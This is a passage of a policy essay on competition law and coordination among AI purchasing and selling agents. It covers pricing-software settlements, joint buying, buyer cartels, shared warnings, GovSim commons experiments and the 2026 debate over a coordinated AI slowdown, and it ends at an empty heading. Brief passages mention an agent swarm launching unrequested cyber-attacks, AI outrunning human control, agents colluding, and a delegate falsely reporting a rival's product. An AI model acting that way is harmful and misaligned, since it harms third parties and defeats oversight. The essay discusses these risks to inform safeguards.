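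RealPage may train its models on other owners' data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from leases still in effect. It may use those owners' rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer. Its models may not identify geographic effects more precisely than by state. RealPage also may not use the software to show one owner's non-public data to another, however old, anonymous or aggregated the data are.

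The settlement also covers how the software turns data into prices. If the software limits daily price changes, the limit must be the same for increases and decreases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting it. These terms matter because a pricing tool can weaken competition through its pricing rules as well as the data it reveals.

A proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, goes further. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains that Willow Bridge may not use a pricing tool trained on other companies' non-public data, and that its own software may not pool data from different owners who have hired the company. A manager with many clients therefore loses comparisons it could have made without contacting another company.

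Court decisions do not suggest that every shared tool needs terms this strict. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case about hotel-pricing software. Steptoe explains that the software relied largely on public data and that hotels did not have to follow its recommendations. In the Atlantic City case described earlier, the plaintiffs alleged that hotels supplied confidential data and usually followed the recommendations they received. An adviser to an FTC commissioner made a similar distinction at a conference that MLex (2026) covered, describing tools built around one company's needs as low-risk and saying that concerns usually arise with tools that combine insights from competitors.

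### State laws on shared pricing software

California and New York passed laws on shared pricing software in 2025. California's AB 325 covers all products and applies to any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. The law forbids using such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it forbids coercing anyone to adopt a price the method recommends. It does not otherwise ban shared software.

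New York's law covers only rented homes but restricts more of what the software does. It forbids landlords to set rents with software that collects and analyses data from two or more owners or managers and recommends rents or other terms. The law covers historical as well as current data and does not exempt public data. A landlord could therefore break New York law by using a tool that RealPage's settlement would allow.

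Such laws can also block useful software. Colorado's governor vetoed a bill on rent-setting algorithms in May 2025, partly because he feared losing a tool that could identify vacant homes. At the same conference, Elizabeth Odette, an assistant attorney general in Minnesota, criticised bills that cover every industry without defining algorithmic pricing properly. She thought states and cities would have more success focusing on a specific problem in one industry.

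### What an agent could receive

The settlements bind only the companies that signed them, but a marketplace could use their terms as a model. The table applies those terms to a heater maker's agent. It assumes that six makers contribute, none has more than 25 per cent of the total, and a third party runs the survey.

| Information | Old survey safe harbour | Agri Stats terms | RealPage terms |
|---|---|---|---|
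| The maker's own figures | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Average return rate, two months old | Too recent for protection | Allowed if anyone can buy it | Allowed if it reveals nothing about supply, demand or prices |
| Average selling price, four months old | Protected | Barred, except in a public price report like the subsidiary's | Barred from the pricing tool |
| One rival's planned output | Not protected | Barred | Barred from the pricing tool |
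| Prices on rivals' public websites | No survey needed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A pricing model trained on rivals' sales from 14 months ago | Not covered | Barred | Allowed only for predicting renewals |

The maker with a 6 per cent return rate could still learn the average under either settlement's terms, so it would keep most of the £20,600 gain. But it could no longer see which rival does best and ask how. A trade association could make up for some of that loss by publishing repair methods without the results of the firms that use them.

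RealPage's terms leave open two questions that matter more when agents do the work. First, the runtime ban does not cover data about rivals that a landlord enters itself, and the American Antitrust Institute asked the Justice Department in its *Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) how much of this data the software could use. An agent could gather a rival's confidential figures elsewhere and enter them every day. Second, the terms treat an asking rent as public if a landlord would give it to "any natural person who reasonably presents himself as a prospective renter", but leave unclear whether a rent quoted only to a renter's AI agent counts. A marketplace that copies these terms should apply the ban to rivals' confidential data whoever enters them, and should use the European Commission's test for public data to judge rents quoted only to agents.

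## Estimating the loss when buyers' agents cannot purchase jointly

A small retailer may learn from a benchmark that it pays more per heater than a large one does, yet be unable to get a lower price alone. It could narrow the gap through *joint purchasing*, in which several buyers combine their orders or negotiate together, but a blanket ban stops their delegates from arranging this. The loss from the ban depends on how much of the saving would have come from lower supply costs and how much would only have moved money from sellers to buyers.

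### Where the savings come from

Suppose six shops in one town each want ten heaters. A separate delivery to each shop costs £80, while one lorry serving all six costs £110, so sharing the lorry saves £370, or about £6 a heater. If each owner spends two hours arranging it, at £25 an hour, their time costs £300 and leaves only £70 of the saving. If AI agents can arrange it for £1 a shop, the shops keep £364. Households save less by pooling, so the cost of arranging it can more easily outweigh the saving. Low-cost negotiation therefore matters most to buyers who have rarely found pooling worthwhile.

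Large orders also earn volume discounts. Part of the discount may reflect real savings, such as those from longer production runs and fewer invoices. The rest may just be what the seller gives up to keep a big customer.

The members then have to divide the discount so that nobody leaves. Suppose three shops want 30, 20 and 10 heaters, and the manufacturer takes £5 off each heater in any order of 50 or more. If they split the £300 saving equally, the two larger shops get £200 between them, but they could order 50 heaters without the third shop and save £250. If each shop instead gets £5 off every heater it buys, the two larger shops get £250 and gain nothing by leaving. *Tasks for agent-based negotiation teams* (2016) reviews older research on buyers' software agents, including designs that divide the surplus so that no agent gains by joining another group. Most of that work dealt only with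 price or with bundles of goods, whereas real shops also disagree about delivery dates and quality.

As with benchmarking, the loss from a ban excludes any savings the buyers could still get in other ways. A wholesaler may already combine the shops' orders, and a manufacturer can publish a group offer that shops join without contacting one another.

### How a large pool reduces trade

Buyers that together make up most of a market can push down the price by buying less. Suppose each extra unit costs more to make, so suppliers will provide *Q* units at £(10 + *Q*) each. Also suppose buyers value the last of those units at £(40 − *Q*). If buyers compete, they buy 15 units at £25 each.

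Buying another unit raises the price of every unit, so the total bill, *Q*(10 + *Q*), rises by 10 + 2*Q*. If all the buyers act as one, they stop buying when that increase equals 40 − *Q*, which happens at 10 units and a price of £20.

The buyers save £5 on each of those 10 units, or £50. They also go without five units that together were worth £12.50 more to them than they cost, so their net gain is £37.50. Suppliers lose the same £50, plus £12.50 of profit on the five missing sales, or £62.50. Buyers and suppliers together are therefore £25 worse off.

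A pool that only saves on delivery, by contrast, benefits both buyers and suppliers. If sharing lorries cuts the cost of supply by £2 a unit and buyers still compete on price, they buy 16 units at £24 each, and each group gains £15.50 in total.

Many pools both cut costs and bargain jointly. In this example, a pool of all buyers that saved £1.82 a unit on delivery would bring the combined gains of buyers and suppliers back to their competitive level. Suppliers would still be £56.25 worse off, so whether the pool is acceptable depends on whose gains count. Buyers and suppliers together would gain more from the same delivery saving without joint bargaining.

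The harm falls quickly as the pool gets smaller. If the pool represents a share *s* of demand and the other buyers continue to buy separately, the value destroyed is

225s³ / ((4 − s²)(2 + s))

For small pools this grows roughly with the cube of the share, so doubling the share multiplies the loss by about eight.

| Pool's share of demand | Cut in the pool's purchases | Price | Value destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
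| 15% | 7% | £24.92 | £0.09 |
| 35% | 15% | £24.53 | £1.06 |
| 50% | 20% | £24.00 | £3.00 |
| 100% | 33% | £20.00 | £25.00 |

Buyers and suppliers gain £225 in total when everyone competes, so a pool with 35 per cent of demand destroys less than 0.5 per cent of that gain. A delivery saving of about 20p on each unit the pool buys would offset that loss. These figures depend on how steeply costs rise. If factories can make any number of heaters at the same unit cost, a pool cannot lower the price by buying less. The calculation also covers only one period. The European Commission warns that powerful buyers can discourage suppliers from investing, especially suppliers that have already spent money to serve those buyers, and this harm may take years to appear.

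A pool can also increase trade if the seller is powerful. With the same costs and demand, a single seller facing separate buyers would sell 10 units at £30. A pool could offer to buy 15 units for an agreed total payment, which would recover the lost £25 and leave both sides better off. The pool would have to negotiate the quantity as well as the price, because a lower price alone might lead the seller to supply less.

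### Evidence from hospitals and medicines

American hospitals have bought supplies through group purchasing organisations for decades. GAO's *Group Purchasing Organizations* (2002), a pilot study by the audit office of the US Congress, compared the groups' prices with those that hospitals negotiated directly. The groups' prices were often higher. Hospitals that used a group's contract paid less for some pacemaker models and much more for others, according to *Hospitals Sometimes Lose Money by Using a Supply Buying Group*, a New York Times report on the study. The largest groups often got no better prices than smaller ones. Hospitals with more than 500 beds often got lower prices on their own, while small and medium-sized hospitals tended to get better prices through a group.

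This pattern fits the example of the six shops, in which pooling helps buyers that are too small to get a good price on their own. But the study does not measure what hospitals would lose under a ban. GAO later told a Federal Trade Commission hearing that almost all the hospitals in the sample belonged to a group, so a hospital that negotiated directly could use its group's price as a fallback and demand a lower one. Without the group, it might have paid more.

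*GAO Weighs in on Group Purchasing Organizations’ Value to Hospitals* (2010) reports that GAO found only one peer-reviewed study from the previous five years on whether the groups saved money. That study was an opinion survey of hospital supply managers, most of whom thought the groups cut their costs.

Hospital mergers offer a rough check, because a merged hospital also buys on a larger scale. *Mergers and Marginal Costs* (Craig, Grennan and Swanson, 2021) used purchase orders from US hospitals between 2009 and 2015. Acquired hospitals saved an average of 1.5 per cent, or $176,000 a year, on supplies. The evidence of savings for the acquiring hospitals was mixed.

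Joint buying of medicines looks more promising. Dubois, Lefouili and Straub (2021), in *Pooled procurement of drugs in low and middle income countries*, studied forty important drugs in seven countries. Centralised public buying brought much lower prices, but the reduction was smaller when fewer firms supplied the drug. Buyers may therefore gain least when they face a powerful seller, which is when they most need bargaining power. The European Commission says joint purchases can also help prevent shortages, a benefit that a price comparison would not measure.

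The evidence supports a larger estimated saving for small buyers of products with several suppliers, and one near zero for large buyers that already negotiate well, so a designer should not assume the same percentage for every pool.

### Whether savings reach customers

When retailers pool their orders, shoppers gain only if the retailers cut their prices. In the Cournot model described earlier, with a straight-line demand curve and *n* identical retailers, a fall in every retailer's unit cost lowers the shop price by *n*/(*n* + 1) of that amount. If four competing retailers each save £5 a heater, the price falls by £4, compared with £2.50 if they act as a cartel.

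A fixed payment from the manufacturer, such as £20,000 to each retailer, would not lower the price in this model, because it does not make the next heater cheaper to sell. For the same reason, the European Commission considers reductions in fixed costs less likely to reach consumers. It looks at how a payment works in practice, because a manufacturer may make next year's lump sum depend on this year's sales.

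Fees can also keep savings from reaching whoever ultimately pays. US buying groups collect fees from vendors and may pass some of them to hospitals. In 2014 GAO recommended that the US health department check whether hospitals were reporting this income properly to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. A hospital that leaves the income out overstates what its supplies cost.

Joint purchasing can even raise shop prices. Rivals that buy most of their goods together have similar costs, so they can more easily settle on a common price. They also have less reason to resist a supplier's price increase if they know their competitors will pay it too. The Commission gives the example of two supermarket chains that have 60 per cent of a retail market and jointly buy products making up 80 per cent of their variable costs. It considers them unlikely to pass on enough of the savings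 to outweigh the harm to competition.

### Joint purchasing and buyers' cartels

According to a European Commission note to the OECD, EU law does not distinguish between cartels of buyers and cartels of sellers, though the Commission has dealt with fewer buyers' cartels. The Competition Law Association counted seven Commission decisions on buyers' cartels and eleven by national authorities over twenty years.

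A legitimate buying group deals with suppliers collectively, either by buying on its members' behalf or by negotiating terms that bind them. In a buyers' cartel, members agree on a price or share their plans, then negotiate separately. The Commission gives the example of five recycling firms that agree on the most they will pay for a used phone and tell one another how their individual negotiations are going. They buy only 12 per cent of used phones, but the Commission would condemn the arrangement without measuring its effects. US agencies likewise treated it as a *per se* offence when an agreement only fixed what each buyer would pay.

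Secrecy is a warning sign of a buyers' cartel but not a requirement, since the Commission has punished some that began fairly openly. A purchasing group lowers its risk of being treated as a cartel by telling suppliers that it negotiates for its members and by putting its purpose and methods in writing. It does not have to name its members, particularly small ones.

Whether AI delegates seem to be buying jointly or running a cartel often depends on who receives their messages. "We will pay at most £42 a heater" is a normal instruction when a retailer's delegate sends it to the agent that negotiates for the whole group. If the delegate sends the same words to rivals' delegates and each retailer then bargains alone, the exchange looks like a cartel. In one example, the Commission approves of an arrangement in which three manufacturers give their quantities, delivery dates and maximum prices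 only to an independent purchasing body, which does not pass them on. The goods in that example account for little of the manufacturers' costs, and several strong competitors remain.

Limits on how much members may buy are a particular concern, because a group exploits its buying power by buying less. A group may reasonably ask members to commit to a minimum order, but it has much less reason to forbid them to buy more elsewhere. The Commission warns that such a limit encourages higher shop prices. It does not generally regard it as a restriction by object when a group temporarily stops ordering a product as a threat while negotiating over it.

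Article 101 applies to agreements between businesses, so it generally does not cover households that pool purchases for their own use. It may still apply to a company that runs those households' agents.

### Published limits on size

Competition authorities have published several thresholds below which they expect joint purchasing to be harmless.

| Source | Limit on buying | Limit on selling | Status |
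|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Members make no more than 15% of purchases | Members make no more than 15% of sales | In force since 2023 |
| US health-care statements | Group makes less than 35% of purchases | Joint purchases cost less than 20% of each competing member's revenue | Withdrawn in 2023 |
| US collaboration guidelines | No more than 20% of each affected market | The same 20% limit | Withdrawn in 2024 |

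The health-care limits come from a policy of the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission, and Steptoe's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* (2026) describes the general 20 per cent limit. Groups that exceed any of these limits can still be allowed to buy jointly. In a European Commission example, 150 small retailers that together have 23 per cent of both markets can pool their orders because two larger competitors limit their power.

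A buyer's share of a market depends on who else its suppliers could sell to. All the hospitals in a region might buy most of the laundry services that hospitals use there, yet far less than 35 per cent of all commercial laundry services. If hospitals offered too little, laundries could serve hotels instead. A heater marketplace should count the manufacturers' sales to other shops and other countries when it calculates a pool's share.

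The US limit on joint purchases as a share of revenue addresses the problem of similar costs. Two competing hospitals could jointly buy bandages and surgical gowns, even if the nearest alternative was 100 miles away, because such supplies account for little of what a hospital charges. Four heater retailers that buy their whole stock together would almost certainly exceed the limit of 20 per cent of revenue.

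The UK's August 2023 guidance largely follows the EU's, according to the law firm Linklaters in *UK buying groups get some pointers in the new Horizontal Guidance*. In the UK authority's consultation on the draft, the In House Competition Lawyer Association called a 15 per cent limit "abnormally low" for purchasing, compared with limits of 25 or 30 per cent elsewhere in competition policy. The worked example supports that complaint if buying power is the only concern, since the loss is tiny at 15 per cent and still small at 35. A lower limit makes more sense where the members also compete as sellers.

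The withdrawn US policy also listed three safeguards for groups above its thresholds:

- Members can buy outside the group.
- An independent negotiator, who works for none of the members, deals with suppliers.
- The group keeps each member's communications confidential from the others.

The Department of Justice relied on these safeguards in January 2020 when it cleared an optometrists' group to start buying lenses and frames. A marketplace could apply all three to agents by running the group's negotiating agent itself, with a separate memory for each member. Numerical limits also help because software can check them before accepting a new member. One expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel disagreed with a 30 per cent threshold in US merger policy but found that it made advising clients easier.

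### Buying groups of AI agents

There is very little evidence on buying groups of modern AI agents. As of early December 2026, there was no known trial in which language-model agents pooled real orders. The consultancy BDO predicts in *How Bot-to-Bot Commerce is Rewriting the Rules of Retail* that agents will combine shoppers' demand before approaching retailers. *SwarmDeal*, an AI group-buying assistant, demonstrates the conversation and the idea of matching shoppers but lacks a full payment system.

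The closest experiments each test only one part of joint purchasing. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) ran 2,400 episodes in which agents based on three models formed groups, and a prompting method designed for forming coalitions made the groups more stable. The paper studied groups in general, with no suppliers to bargain with. It also notes that little earlier work had studied coalitions of LLM agents.

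*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tests bargaining between a buyer and a seller who does not know the buyer's demand. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment, the kind of contract a pool of buyers would need when facing a powerful seller. The agents reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and captured 95.4 per cent of the largest possible joint gain, before any deduction for delay. They took about three rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. This suggests that an agent could negotiate for a pool once the pool exists. The paper does not show whether several buyers' agents would report their needs honestly to the pool or keep their commitments to it.

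Experiments also don't show how readily buyers' agents would form a cartel. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) notes that most earlier studies used AI agents for sellers but not for buyers, and it too tests collusion between sellers.

Large firms already use purchasing agents individually. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that Walmart uses agents from Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Shoppers have been slower to adopt them. A study cited in AI Founders' *AI agenti objednali za týden čtyři jízdy Uberem z 320 milionů* (2026) found that agents completed 1.52 per cent of US online orders in October 2026, and that they were used more for groceries than for expensive goods.

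At that rate, a ban would cost shoppers little for now. If a marketplace sells 200,000 heaters in a season, agents would buy about 3,040 of them. If half of those purchases could join a pool and save £3 each, the ban would cost shoppers about £4,600. If agents bought 30 per cent of the heaters, the cost would be £90,000 under the same assumptions. Small shops could lose larger sums much sooner, since six of them can save £364 on one shared delivery.

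## Estimating the loss when coordination would protect third parties

When six shops share a lorry, each sees the saving on its own delivery bill. Other coordination mainly protects third parties, and the loss from banning it doesn't appear in any principal's accounts.

Suppose a batch of heaters has a plug that overheats. Each of the four retailers sells 1,000 heaters a week from the batch, and a retailer would need eight weeks of its own complaints to tell a fault from bad luck. If the retailers' delegates pool their complaints, they have as much evidence after two weeks. A ban on pooling keeps the batch on sale for six more weeks, during which the retailers sell another 24,000 heaters. If one in 4,000 catches fire, the ban leads to six more fires.

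Those fires happen in the homes of customers and their neighbours. Meanwhile the retailers, at a margin of £10 a heater, earn £240,000 from the extra sales. They may have to pay for a recall later, but until then their accounts show the ban as a gain. A designer therefore needs figures from people outside the marketplace, such as fire services, insurers and hospitals. The estimate can start as a count, before anyone puts a value on a fire:

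harms avoided = n × t × h × a

Here *n* is the number of people or products newly exposed to the danger each week, *t* is how many weeks earlier the danger is discovered, *h* is the chance that each exposure leads to harm, and *a* is the share of the danger that recipients remove by acting. If one of the four retailers ignores the evidence, *a* is 0.75 and the exchange prevents 4.5 fires on average instead of six.

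Of these, *t* is usually the hardest to estimate, because it depends on who else would find the fault. If all four retailers return faulty heaters to the manufacturer and it checks them promptly, pooling might save no time.

### Warnings

A warning about a faulty product, a fraud or a cyber-attack rarely needs to mention prices, output or business plans, so its content makes it fairly easy to tell apart from collusion. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 separates the two this way. It exempts rivals from antitrust liability when they exchange technical signs of an attack, such as the address it came from, or ways to defend against it. They must do so for a cybersecurity purpose and first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The exemption does not cover price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or competitive plans.

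To copy this structure, a marketplace could define a type of message by its purpose and list what such messages may not contain. The Act itself may no longer protect the marketplace's users, because Congress wrote it to expire after ten years, let it lapse at the end of September 2025, and renewed it that November only for a short period.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act gives American banks similar protection when they tell one another about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. To qualify, banks must register with the Treasury, keep the information secure and use it only for permitted purposes.

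Firms may not share information even when they are allowed to. The US Department of Homeland Security runs an automated channel for sharing signs of cyber-attacks, and its inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of signs shared there had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. The exemption was in force throughout. The figure excludes sharing through industry groups and does not show how many attacks the sharing prevented.

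Research on phishing gives a better idea of the harm done when warnings aren't shared. In *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (2008), Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton compared six months of lists of fraudulent websites, including those of two companies that banks paid to get such sites removed. Each company was unaware of many sites that others already knew about, and those sites stayed online longer as a result. But the companies had commercial reasons to keep their lists to themselves, so a designer estimating the loss from a rule should count only the warnings that delegates would send if the rule allowed it.

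A delegate could also drive a rival's heater off the market in an afternoon by falsely reporting that it overheats, particularly if buyers' delegates act on warnings automatically. The marketplace should be able to trace each warning to a principal, ask for evidence and give the accused seller a quick way to reply.

### Restraint in using a shared resource

Firms that share a fishery, a river or an electricity grid may each gain by taking a little more, but if they all do, they ruin it. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim to test whether language-model agents could avoid this. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit.

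The agents can take 10 tons each per month indefinitely, for a total of 600 tons over a 12-month run. If they try to take 12 tons each per month, the lake holds 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and they empty it in the third, with a total catch of 160 tons. The same arithmetic applies to two other scenarios, a shared pasture and a polluted river.

Most of the fifteen models did badly. The best, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for the full year in 53 per cent of runs, while many smaller models exhausted it in the first month. Newer models have long since replaced them all, so the survival rates are mainly of historical interest.

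The test without communication is more useful to a designer. Piatti and colleagues removed discussion for the four models that had preserved the resource in more than 10 per cent of runs, and found that the silent agents overused it by 22 per cent. This measure counts how often agents exceeded the sustainable level, so it cannot be converted directly into lost fish or additional collapses.

Negotiation made up 54 per cent of what the agents said, and information exchange made up 45 per cent. A message format that allowed facts about the lake but no proposals would therefore have blocked more than half of the conversation.

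An instruction might replace some of the lost coordination. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much the group could take before the resource shrank, and the resource lasted four months longer on average. The agents could still talk in these runs, so we can't tell whether the sentence would work as well if communication were banned. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that large models could preserve the resource with or without the sentence, while smaller ones failed without it.

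More recent work lets agents make rules as well as talk. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery can write rules, vote on them, penalise excessive catches, move resources between members and expel a member. When fish were plentiful, all five agents survived 22.5 percentage points more often with self-government than without it. When the lake could not feed all five, the advantage disappeared. A designer therefore cannot apply one figure to every resource, and first needs to know how close the resource in question is to collapse.

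Cooperation may be easier in GovSim than in many real cases because its agents have equal rights and lose their own income if the lake dies. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) removes the equal rights by adding an agent that is allowed to take everything left in the pool. When factories pollute a river that other people drink from, the factories don't bear the loss themselves. Talking is likely to achieve less there, because restraint costs the factories money and benefits other people.

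An agreement to limit catches is also an agreement between rivals to limit output, so fish buyers may pay more this month. The size of the limit helps show whether the agreement is collusive. If the five agents take 8 tons each from a full lake, 60 tons remain and grow back to 100, just as 50 would. Buyers get 10 tons less each month, with no benefit to the lake. A limit that is too low need not be deliberate, since Piatti and colleagues noticed that GPT-4-turbo tended to propose cautious limits below the sustainable level. It is safer for an independent body to set the total catch, as governments do in many real fisheries, and for delegates to discuss only how to stay within it.

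### Joint pauses

Trading software can send a market into a spiral before anyone can work out what is happening. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of multi-agent systems. A pause in trading, often called a *circuit breaker*, gives people time to check whether a price reflects real news or a fault.

If one trading venue pauses, orders may simply move to others. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while rival exchanges carried on. In the futures market, where one exchange handled the main contract, prices recovered after a five-second pause. US exchanges now stop trading together for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent, again at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. They halted trading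 four times under these rules in March 2020.

Pauses can also make a panic worse. China introduced market-wide halts on 4 January 2016. A rise or fall of 5 per cent stopped trading for 15 minutes, and one of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. Falling share prices triggered both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the scheme. Traders may have rushed to sell before a halt stopped them.

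The heater marketplace can build a trigger into its software that pauses its delegates together without any messages between them. A blanket ban then sacrifices no protection for third parties. The loss arises in open environments, where no operator can stop every delegate. A delegate that pauses alone there loses business to those that continue, so it needs assurance that others will stop too.

The American market-wide halts respond only to falling prices, so they would be a poor model for a marketplace that sells goods, where sellers would welcome a halt every time competition pushed prices down. The marketplace's trigger should respond equally to sharp rises and falls, like the symmetrical limits in the RealPage settlement, and no seller's delegate should be able to set it off alone.

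### Shared incident reports

A firm may learn little from a single near miss, but twenty similar ones across an industry would reveal a pattern. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. An airline can learn about a confusing runway sign this way without learning anything about a rival's fares.

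A marketplace could run a similar register for failures involving AI delegates, such as a forged order that one of them accepted. Delegates could still report to the register under a ban on messages between them, but not under a broader rule against disclosing any non-public information. Nobody might notice the loss of those reports until the same forgery had worked on all four retailers. The register should still delay publishing technical details that would help an attacker until the affected firms have fixed the weakness.

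### The 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

In September 2026, AI companies asked for permission to coordinate on a much larger scale. Their proposal concerned talks between companies rather than messages between delegates, but it raised the same question of how far rivals may agree to restrain themselves to protect third parties.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. The other was that a swarm of agents had carried out cyber-attacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

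Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, then agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Governments would later seek a wider international arrangement. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second needed government support because some of the coordination would be "legally challenging". *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without legal problems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk publicly supported the call to slow down.

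Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He said regulation would create barriers that protect established companies from newcomers. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that he was giving a personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown as well as talks about safety.

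Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The EU's antitrust chief, according to the headline, saw competition as a way to reduce risk. That could be true if customers prefer safer systems, but it is less convincing for harms to people who are not customers.

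Other critics focused on who would benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse but also proposed a way to structure safety talks. A company can have a selfish reason to support a rule that also protects the public, so these motives justify close scrutiny but don't show whether a slowdown would help.

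Coordination carried real legal risk. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers an antitrust suit, reported on 21 September, alleging that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown that might harm paying subscribers. Eight days later, technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. The next day, Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) reported that the FTC would investigate OpenAI and Anthropic.

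Antitrust experts mostly opposed a special exemption but disagreed about how much existing law allows. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey published on 17 November, the most common answer was that guidance would help and an exemption would not. One respondent thought a standards body could handle the safety concerns under current law. Another preferred direct regulation, because the major developers had shown that their incentives did not lead them to protect the public. At least one respondent would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination.

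Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Felstead had written in March, in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), that policymakers had the tools to permit such work. But he later warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. These views are compatible because sharing test results restrains competition far less than agreeing when to release a product.

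In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and broader pacing measures. Companies have much less need to agree on a limit if a statute sets the same one for all of them. This would ease the antitrust problem but not answer Ferguson's complaint, since established companies can usually bear the cost of regulation more easily than newcomers. No antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown was publicly known as of early December 2026.

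### Safety as a pretext

Companies have often defended restraints of trade on safety grounds, as the steel-conduit makers did when they kept plastic pipe out of the electrical code. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the leading US case, the society's ban on competitive bidding stopped engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether price competition would lead to dangerous work, because Congress had decided in favour of competition and the courts could not make an exception for dangerous products.

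Environmental cooperation has produced similar cases. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls. They settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after finding that they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine because it revealed the cartel. In both cases the companies were accused of holding back technology that would have protected outsiders. The AI companies want to hold back a technology they consider dangerous, but an authority would have to judge whether the danger was real.

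The objection applies much less to warnings and incident reports. A warning about a faulty plug leaves every retailer free to set its own price and stock, and it helps shoppers choose. Under the 1978 judgment, ethical rules may also be lawful if they promote competition. Limits on fishing or on the pace of AI development are harder to defend in a US court because they directly restrict output or innovation.

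### Narrower agreements and advance review

Rivals can reduce the conflict with competition law by agreeing only on what safety requires. Heater makers could agree on a test for overheating plugs and publish the results, while each decides alone what to sell and when. AI companies could share a test for dangerous behaviour without agreeing on release dates. A shared test would not satisfy someone who thinks each company will release too early unless the others also wait. An agreement to wait needs stronger evidence of danger than a shared test does, as well as an end date and someone independent to decide when the danger has passed.

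An authority can also review an arrangement before it starts. The Justice Department issues *business review letters*, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposal. In 2014 it used one to clear a platform for sharing cyber-threat data, and during the pandemic it promised answers on urgent health proposals within seven days. A letter does not stop private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers of an AI company, from suing. Delegates cannot wait a week to send a warning, but a marketplace could submit its rules for warnings for review once, then apply them to every later message.

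The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Constantin writes that it has since created only one soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors, which covers sustainability. The European Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions, but that guidance does not bind courts.

The sustainability rules in the Commission's 2023 guidelines show what a safe harbour for protective agreements could look like. As with other standards, the process for setting a sustainability standard must be open, adoption must be voluntary, and outsiders must have access to the result. Participants must also remain free to exceed the standard, and may exchange only the sensitive information it requires. Finally, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants must together hold no more than 20 per cent of any affected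 market.

An agreement outside the safe harbour can still qualify for the general exemption, but only some benefits to outsiders count. The Commission counts a wider social benefit if the people who receive it largely overlap with the buyers who pay for it. Cleaner air from cleaner fuel can count, because the drivers who pay more for the fuel also breathe the air. Cleaner water around a sustainable cotton field would not, because someone who buys a shirt made from the cotton probably doesn't live nearby. UK guidance is broader for agreements that combat climate change, for which the CMA counts benefits to all UK consumers.

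Under the EU approach, an agreement that made heaters more expensive but prevented fires would be easier to justify by the safety of the buyers than by the safety of their neighbours.

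## Measuring what a restriction prevents and what it blocks

Fire services and insurers can help a designer estimate the harm from a blocked warning, but no outside body records how much collusion a restriction prevents. The designer can measure this by simulating the market with and without the restriction. The same simulation can check the estimates of lost coordination if it includes tasks in which coordination is useful.

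### A paired trial

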